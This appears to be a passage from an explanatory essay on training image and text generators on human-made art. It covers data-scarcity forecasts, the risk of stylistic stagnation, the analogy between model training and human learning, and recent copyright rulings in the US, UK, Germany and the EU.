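Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, projected that the largest training sets would match the total stock of images sometime between 2030 and 2060. *Will We Have Enough Data?*, a summary of their work, puts that stock at 1 to 10 trillion images, growing by about 8 percent a year. The largest training sets then had about a billion images. Even at the low end, a year's growth would be 80 billion images, or about 80 times the size of those training sets. Most of the images in the stock are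 presumably ordinary photographs. The researchers were less confident about images than about text.

Text is scarcer. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that people had written the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that language models would be using all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. The 2022 projection had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. Villalobos and colleagues attribute the later date to findings that carefully filtered web pages are good training material and that a model can usefully train on the same text several times. The spread of generated text, which Visokay and colleagues measured, also makes new human text harder to identify.

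"Running out" in these forecasts means that training sets can't keep growing by adding more of the same kind of data. The existing text would still be there, and models wouldn't necessarily get worse, because a developer could train next year's model on the same text with a better method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also points to other sources, including video, which could supply 100 to 1,000 times as many tokens as the public internet's high-quality text. But a frame of video contains less meaning than a paragraph, so developers would need better ways of learning from it.

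### New subjects and new styles

A large archive helps much less against stagnation. Peukert and colleagues note that old data are enough for many purposes but become outdated where the world keeps changing. If painters start a movement in 2030 and the next training set includes none of their pictures, someone who types the movement's name will get a guess based on the words in it. Users could describe the style or fine-tune the generator on examples, but only if they had seen the paintings elsewhere.

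Photographs will keep supplying new subjects, such as the latest cars, but they contribute much less to new ways of drawing or painting. Without new art, generators might still find some of these, as in the experiments on art-free training, but people would have to recognise the promising ones.

However, Ren and colleagues found that a generator can learn a new style from very few examples. Stagnation therefore depends much more on whether a few dozen pictures in each new style are available than on whether the total number of new pictures falls by 10 or 20 percent.

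Suppose each artist has a 20 percent chance of withholding their work from AI developers. If only one artist ever works in a new style, there is a 20 percent chance that generators never learn it. If five artists work in the style and decide independently, the chance that all of them withhold their work is about 1 in 3,000. But the real risk could be much closer to 20 percent, because members of a movement tend to know one another and may share a dislike of AI, as 99 percent of the artists surveyed by Jiang and colleagues did.

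The loss would be especially damaging if the most original artists were the most likely to withhold their work. The evidence on this is mixed. On DeviantArt, Lin found that better artists did not cut back more than others and that artists did not hold back their best pieces in particular. On Unsplash, successful photographers cut back more than others, and new uploads became about 30 percent less novel, judging by their keywords. Peukert and colleagues attribute the drop in novelty mostly to a change in who was uploading. Keywords mainly describe what a photograph shows, so this finding is more about subjects than styles.

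Withheld work can still become available. Other artists may imitate a style and post the results, or a developer may pay for a licence. Developers would have more reason to pay if generators' output began to look dated. Some creators also share their work freely. About half of *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, dates from 2020 or later. But restrictions can also increase, as when Unsplash introduced a paid service in 2022 whose licence forbids using the pictures for machine learning.

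None of this would help if fewer people became artists. The posting and sales studies follow artists for at most a few years after generators appeared, which is too short to test Bertram's fear that art schools and the jobs around them will disappear. One illustrator in the survey by Jiang and colleagues described younger artists giving up because they see no future in art. The 4.3 percent fall in new human creators on Pixiv is small, and many of those people were probably hobbyists. If fewer people are now training to be professional artists, the missing styles could take a decade or more to become noticeable.

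## Is training on human art like the way artists learn?

Many artists who withhold their work from AI developers object to its use without permission. AI companies often reply that artists also learn from other people's work without asking. The Authors Guild, which rejects the comparison, notes that one American judge has accepted it and another has not. The argument has three steps:

1. Artists may study other people's work without permission.
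2. Training a generator is the same as studying, in every respect that matters.
3. Developers may therefore train generators on artists' work without permission.

Generators differ from painters in many ways, but most of the differences are irrelevant. The argument that developers may train models on art because artists may study it freely fails only if some difference affects the reasons for letting artists do so. Artists' freedom to study also has a limit, because a student who can't afford a book isn't allowed to steal it. So even if the comparison holds, it gives developers no right to use pirated works.

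### How similar is the learning?

Painters and generators both learn patterns. Someone who studies a thousand portraits learns where the eyes usually go without remembering every portrait. The two networks that generated nearly the same faces after training on different photographs also learned general patterns without remembering every photograph. Painters don't learn by estimating the noise in two billion pictures, but that large difference in procedure doesn't seem to matter morally by itself.

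Copying is a more relevant difference. A developer has to store copies of works before a program can train on them, while a visitor to a gallery only looks. Most lawsuits about training focus on these copies. The copies may matter less morally, because anyone who opens a picture in a web browser also makes a temporary copy, and art students have long copied paintings for practice.

Generative models train on far more material than a person could take in. Someone who looked at one picture a second for eight hours a day would need about 190 years to see Stable Diffusion's two billion training images. Reading Llama 3's training text at 250 words a minute would take about 250,000 years of eight-hour days. People evidently learn far more from each example. Scale can also change whether something is acceptable. For example, letting people fish from a pier doesn't imply that a trawler may take every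 fish in the bay.

Painters also learn from many things besides art. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a case brought by thirteen authors, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the example of an image generator whose training data contain only one bridge, the Golden Gate. The generator would probably draw an orange-red suspension bridge if asked for a bridge. A person who had seen only that bridge might still think of laying a log across a stream. Photographs can supply some of this wider experience, as they did for the generator that Ren and colleagues trained on almost no art. But artists have a stronger claim to some say in how a generator is used when more of its abilities come from them.

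Another difference is that models can recall some works exactly. Llama 3.1 70B can recite nearly all of a Harry Potter book, which hardly any reader could do. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, regret that researchers call this "memorization", because the word suggests a student preparing for an exam, while researchers mean something more technical. Even if models did learn as people do, that wouldn't excuse copied outputs. In 1976 an American court held George Harrison liable for subconsciously copying the Chiffons' "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord", although he had picked up the tune as people normally do.

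The most important difference is probably the scale of competition. Students often compete with the artists they studied, but each student takes years to train and can make a limited number of pictures. A company can train one generator and sell it to millions of people. The Copyright Alliance, in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, calls the comparison with schoolchildren "absurd" because of generators' speed, scale and ability to reproduce works.

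### Would similarity justify training?

Even if generators learned exactly as people do, that alone would not make training acceptable. People may watch a film in a cinema and describe the plot to their friends, but they may not record it. Cinemas would ban even a camera that worked exactly like an eye, because of what people could do with the recording.

There are at least three plausible reasons for letting people study art freely. They can't avoid learning from what they see, nobody could enforce a rule against it, and those who become artists make work that others can learn from. The first reason doesn't apply to a company, which chooses what to train on, and the second applies less because a company can keep records of what it trains on. The third might apply if generated pictures were useful to other artists, but few of the artists in the surveys would consider that a fair exchange.

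Training could also be acceptable if it were nothing like human learning. Search engines copy billions of web pages to build an index, and people can defend that copying without claiming that search engines read the way humans do. Developers could argue that generators benefit the public, or that they mostly learn facts and general patterns that nobody should own. These arguments seem stronger than the comparison with artists, since they deal directly with what generators do.

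### Consent, credit and pay

Artists who want a say over training usually ask for consent, credit or payment. A consent rule can be opt-in, which requires developers to ask before using a work, or opt-out, like the European Union's, which lets them use lawfully accessible work for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved the right to that use.

In *The Battle for Data*, research funded by Meta, Biga (2026) favours opting out, because developers would otherwise need a licence for every item. He accepts that any rule that makes training easier leaves owners with less direct benefit, but points out that copyright still applies to what a generator produces. He also says that opting out needs clear rules and a standard machine-readable notice. Even then, an artist can mark her own website but may not be able to mark copies of her pictures posted by others.

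Copyright gives an artist limited protection against a model's output. It covers the particular expression in a work, not the ideas behind it, so a new picture in her general style may not infringe her copyright. To prevent such imitations, she would need some control over training or a different kind of law.

Crediting artists is simple when a user types an artist's name or fine-tunes a generator on one artist's pictures. It is much harder when thousands of works each had a tiny influence on an output, though the developer could at least publish a list of its training data. Human artists generally have no duty to list their influences, so anyone who demands that developers give credit assumes that training differs from ordinary study in some important way.

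Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* reports that companies including OpenAI and Meta call unlicensed training both legal and necessary. Meta first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. According to the *Kadrey* ruling, Meta then found that the rights it needed were generally held by individual authors rather than publishers, and that no organisation could license those authors' works collectively.

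Judge Vince Chhabria, who wrote the ruling, was not persuaded that this made payment impossible. He said the companies "will figure out a way to compensate copyright holders" if the works are as necessary as they claim. Some already have. In an October 2026 court brief, the Copyright Alliance cites Amazon's deal with the New York Times and Stability AI's partnerships with Universal and Warner Music.

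Those deals are with companies that own large catalogues. Individual illustrators might get very little. If a developer divided $100 million equally among two billion images, each image would earn five cents, and an artist with a thousand of them would get $50. The amount would be higher if the budget were larger, the training set were smaller, or the developer paid more for the works it most wanted. For many artists, though, the right to refuse could matter more than a share of the fee.

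### Two American judges on human learning

American courts decide many of these cases under the doctrine of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied and the effect on its market. A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, which roughly means it serves a new purpose.

In June 2025 two judges in the same California court reached similar results for different reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic for training Claude on their books. Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use. He compared the models to "any reader aspiring to be a writer" and found that they had trained on the books "to turn a hard corner and create something different", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Judge Calls Anthropic’s Training of LLMs with Authors’ Works ‘Quintessentially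 Transformative’* (2025).

Alsup's ruling also covered how Anthropic got the books. Wakefield, Hayes and colleagues' *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* explains that he allowed the company to buy printed books, scan them, destroy the originals and train on the scans. He did not excuse its library of pirated books. Anthropic settled the remaining claims for about $1.5 billion. The settlement covers only past liability for pirated works, according to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*. Similarly, a person who learned to write from stolen books would be free to write but still liable for the theft.

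Chhabria decided the case against Meta two days later. He too found training highly transformative, but he thought Alsup had paid too little attention to the market. Alsup had compared the authors' complaint to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce "an explosion of competing works". Chhabria called the analogy "inapt", because one person with a generator can produce countless competing works with very little time or creativity.

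He gave the example of biographies. People might still read Robert Caro's famous book on Lyndon Johnson, but large numbers of generated biographies could reduce sales of less well-known ones, and fewer people would then write biographies. He thought this kind of harm would probably make unlicensed training illegal in many cases, but the writers suing Meta had presented no evidence of it, so Meta won.

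The plaintiffs had also argued that Llama could reproduce text from their books, but Chhabria found that it couldn't reproduce enough to matter. This fits the later measurements, which showed that Llama had memorised almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey. An author whose book Llama could reproduce would have had a stronger argument.

Lawfare replies to Chhabria that new media can also enlarge the market for existing works, and that this kind of harm is hard to predict. In the stock-image marketplace, total sales rose while sales of images made without AI fell, which supports part of each view. Authors also face the problem that a model trained on everyone else's romance novels might flood the market just as fast, so the harm to any one author may depend very little on whether the developer copied that author's books.

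Both judges rejected the argument that authors had lost the licence fees Meta or Anthropic should have paid. Chhabria considered it circular, since a developer owes a fee only if the law already requires permission. The Authors Guild objects in *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* that companies already buy such licences, so the market exists. That is true, but companies sometimes pay to avoid a lawsuit or get better access to the files, so existing deals don't by themselves show that the law requires payment.

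### An appeal about a search engine

In September 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained an AI system on copyrighted text. The system was a legal search engine built to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law.

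Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, writes for the court that Westlaw's headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's copying was not fair use. ROSS had wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Its system answered questions only with passages from existing court opinions and did not generate text.

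The ruling shows that copying work to train a machine-learning system isn't automatically fair use. It is a weaker guide to how courts will rule on image generators, which can make pictures for many purposes that the training pictures didn't serve. An illustrator could still argue that a generator sold for making book covers competes with her as directly as ROSS did with Westlaw.

### Does a trained model contain copies?

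Two European cases from November 2025 concern the finished model. In London, Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. Lemley and Cooper describe the two courts' findings as opposite, but the facts and the legal questions also differed:

| | Getty v. Stability AI | GEMA v. OpenAI |
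|---|---|---|
| Works | Photographs | Song lyrics |
| Model | Stable Diffusion | The models behind ChatGPT |
| Evidence of stored copies | The evidence was that the model held none | The lyrics appeared in ChatGPT's answers |
| Main legal question about the model | Is an imported model an "infringing copy"? | Is a model that memorised lyrics a reproduction of them? |
| Answer | No | Yes |

The English case had narrowed before the trial. Stability AI had trained the model in the United States, so Getty relied on a rule against importing or distributing infringing copies. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it would have infringed copyright if Stability AI had done so in Britain. Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Getty did not claim the model stored its photographs. The judge could not see how something could be an infringing copy "if it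 has never consisted of/stored/contained a copy".

Someone who learned songs from pirated records could make the same distinction. She might be in trouble for copying the records, but if she flew to London remembering the songs, she would not be bringing a pirated record with her.

Getty won part of a trademark claim because some generated images contained its watermark. This weakens the comparison with artists, since a painter who studied Getty's photographs would know not to paint the watermark.

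The German court had evidence that ChatGPT's answers contained the lyrics, and it also applied different law. EU countries must give authors control over reproduction of their work "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". That wording can cover lyrics stored in a model's parameters, even though nobody could read them by opening the file.

The rulings may therefore conflict less than their results suggest. If Getty had shown that Stable Diffusion stored one of its photographs, the English judge's main objection would not have applied to that photograph. The finding that the model held no copies was based on the evidence in that trial. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* had already reported that researchers extracted near-copies of some other pictures from an early version of Stable Diffusion.

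Lemley and Cooper write that American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it memorised. They expect courts to treat it as a copy only if people can easily extract the work. By that test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably be a copy of the first Harry Potter book but not of *Sandman Slim*. Lemley previously represented AI companies in some of these cases, though neither author thinks this test is ideal policy. Grimmelmann (2024) argues more broadly in *The Files are in the Computer* that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it, even if it never produces the work for a user.

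A stored copy would not necessarily be illegal in the United States. According to the law firm Finnegan, Alsup assumed for his ruling that Anthropic's models kept "compressed" copies of the books, and he still found the training to be fair use.

### Cases still open

Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The appeal will leave some issues unsettled, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates. Getty had permission to appeal on the import claim, so a ruling may do little to clarify the law on training in Britain or on generated pictures that resemble existing ones.

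Artists filed *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the case closest to the dispute over recombination, in California in January 2023. In their original complaint, they called Stable Diffusion a "collage tool" that remixes artists' work. The court rejected an early claim that the model infringed copyright simply because it had trained on their pictures. Other copyright claims continue against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) gives 29 September 2027 as the date of the next major hearing, at which the judge could decide some claims without a trial. No trial date has been set.

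Taken literally, "collage" describes most generated pictures poorly, because even in the patch theory the pieces end up only about three pixels wide. It better describes outputs in which a recognisable sofa from the training data reappears in a new room. The artists can win without every output being a collage, but they will need to show that the defendants copied their works in a way the law forbids.

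The European Union's highest court is considering its first case about generative AI, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*. Like Company, which runs Hungarian websites, sued Google because the Gemini chatbot had used its news articles to answer questions. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on the articles, so he warned that some of his views on these questions are provisional (Szpunar, 2026).

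The Advocate General thinks EU law generally allows training under its exception for automated analysis. He is less favourable to chatbots that look up an article while answering, which is more like writing with the article open on the desk than having learned from it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press summary of the opinion, it matters whether the chatbot got past a barrier such as a paywall, and whether its answer only reports the facts or reuses the article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. The judges have not yet ruled and don't have to follow his advice.

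In October, the Copyright Alliance filed a brief in New York opposing OpenAI's request for a ruling without a trial. The number of cases is still growing. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending suits, and Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, reports eight new ones in November alone.

### What the rulings say about novelty

Courts rarely need to decide whether a generative model can make something new. When Judges Alsup and Chhabria called training transformative, they mainly compared the purpose of a language model with that of a book. A model could pass that test even if half its stories had the same subject.

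A finding that an output doesn't infringe copyright is weak evidence that the output is original, because a dull story built from familiar ideas may copy nobody's protected expression. The Munich ruling is evidence that OpenAI's models had memorised particular lyrics, but a model that can reproduce one song may still write a new one.

Chhabria's ruling states that the patterns in a model's training data limit what the model can produce. The parties did not dispute this description, so the court had no reason to test it. His bridge example makes sense for a generator that has seen only one bridge, but in the experiments with shapes and colours, generators trained on more varied examples did better at combinations they had not seen.

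The *Andersen* case could produce more relevant evidence, because the artists may try to show how particular pictures influenced a generator's outputs. Their opening expert reports are due on 8 December 2026.
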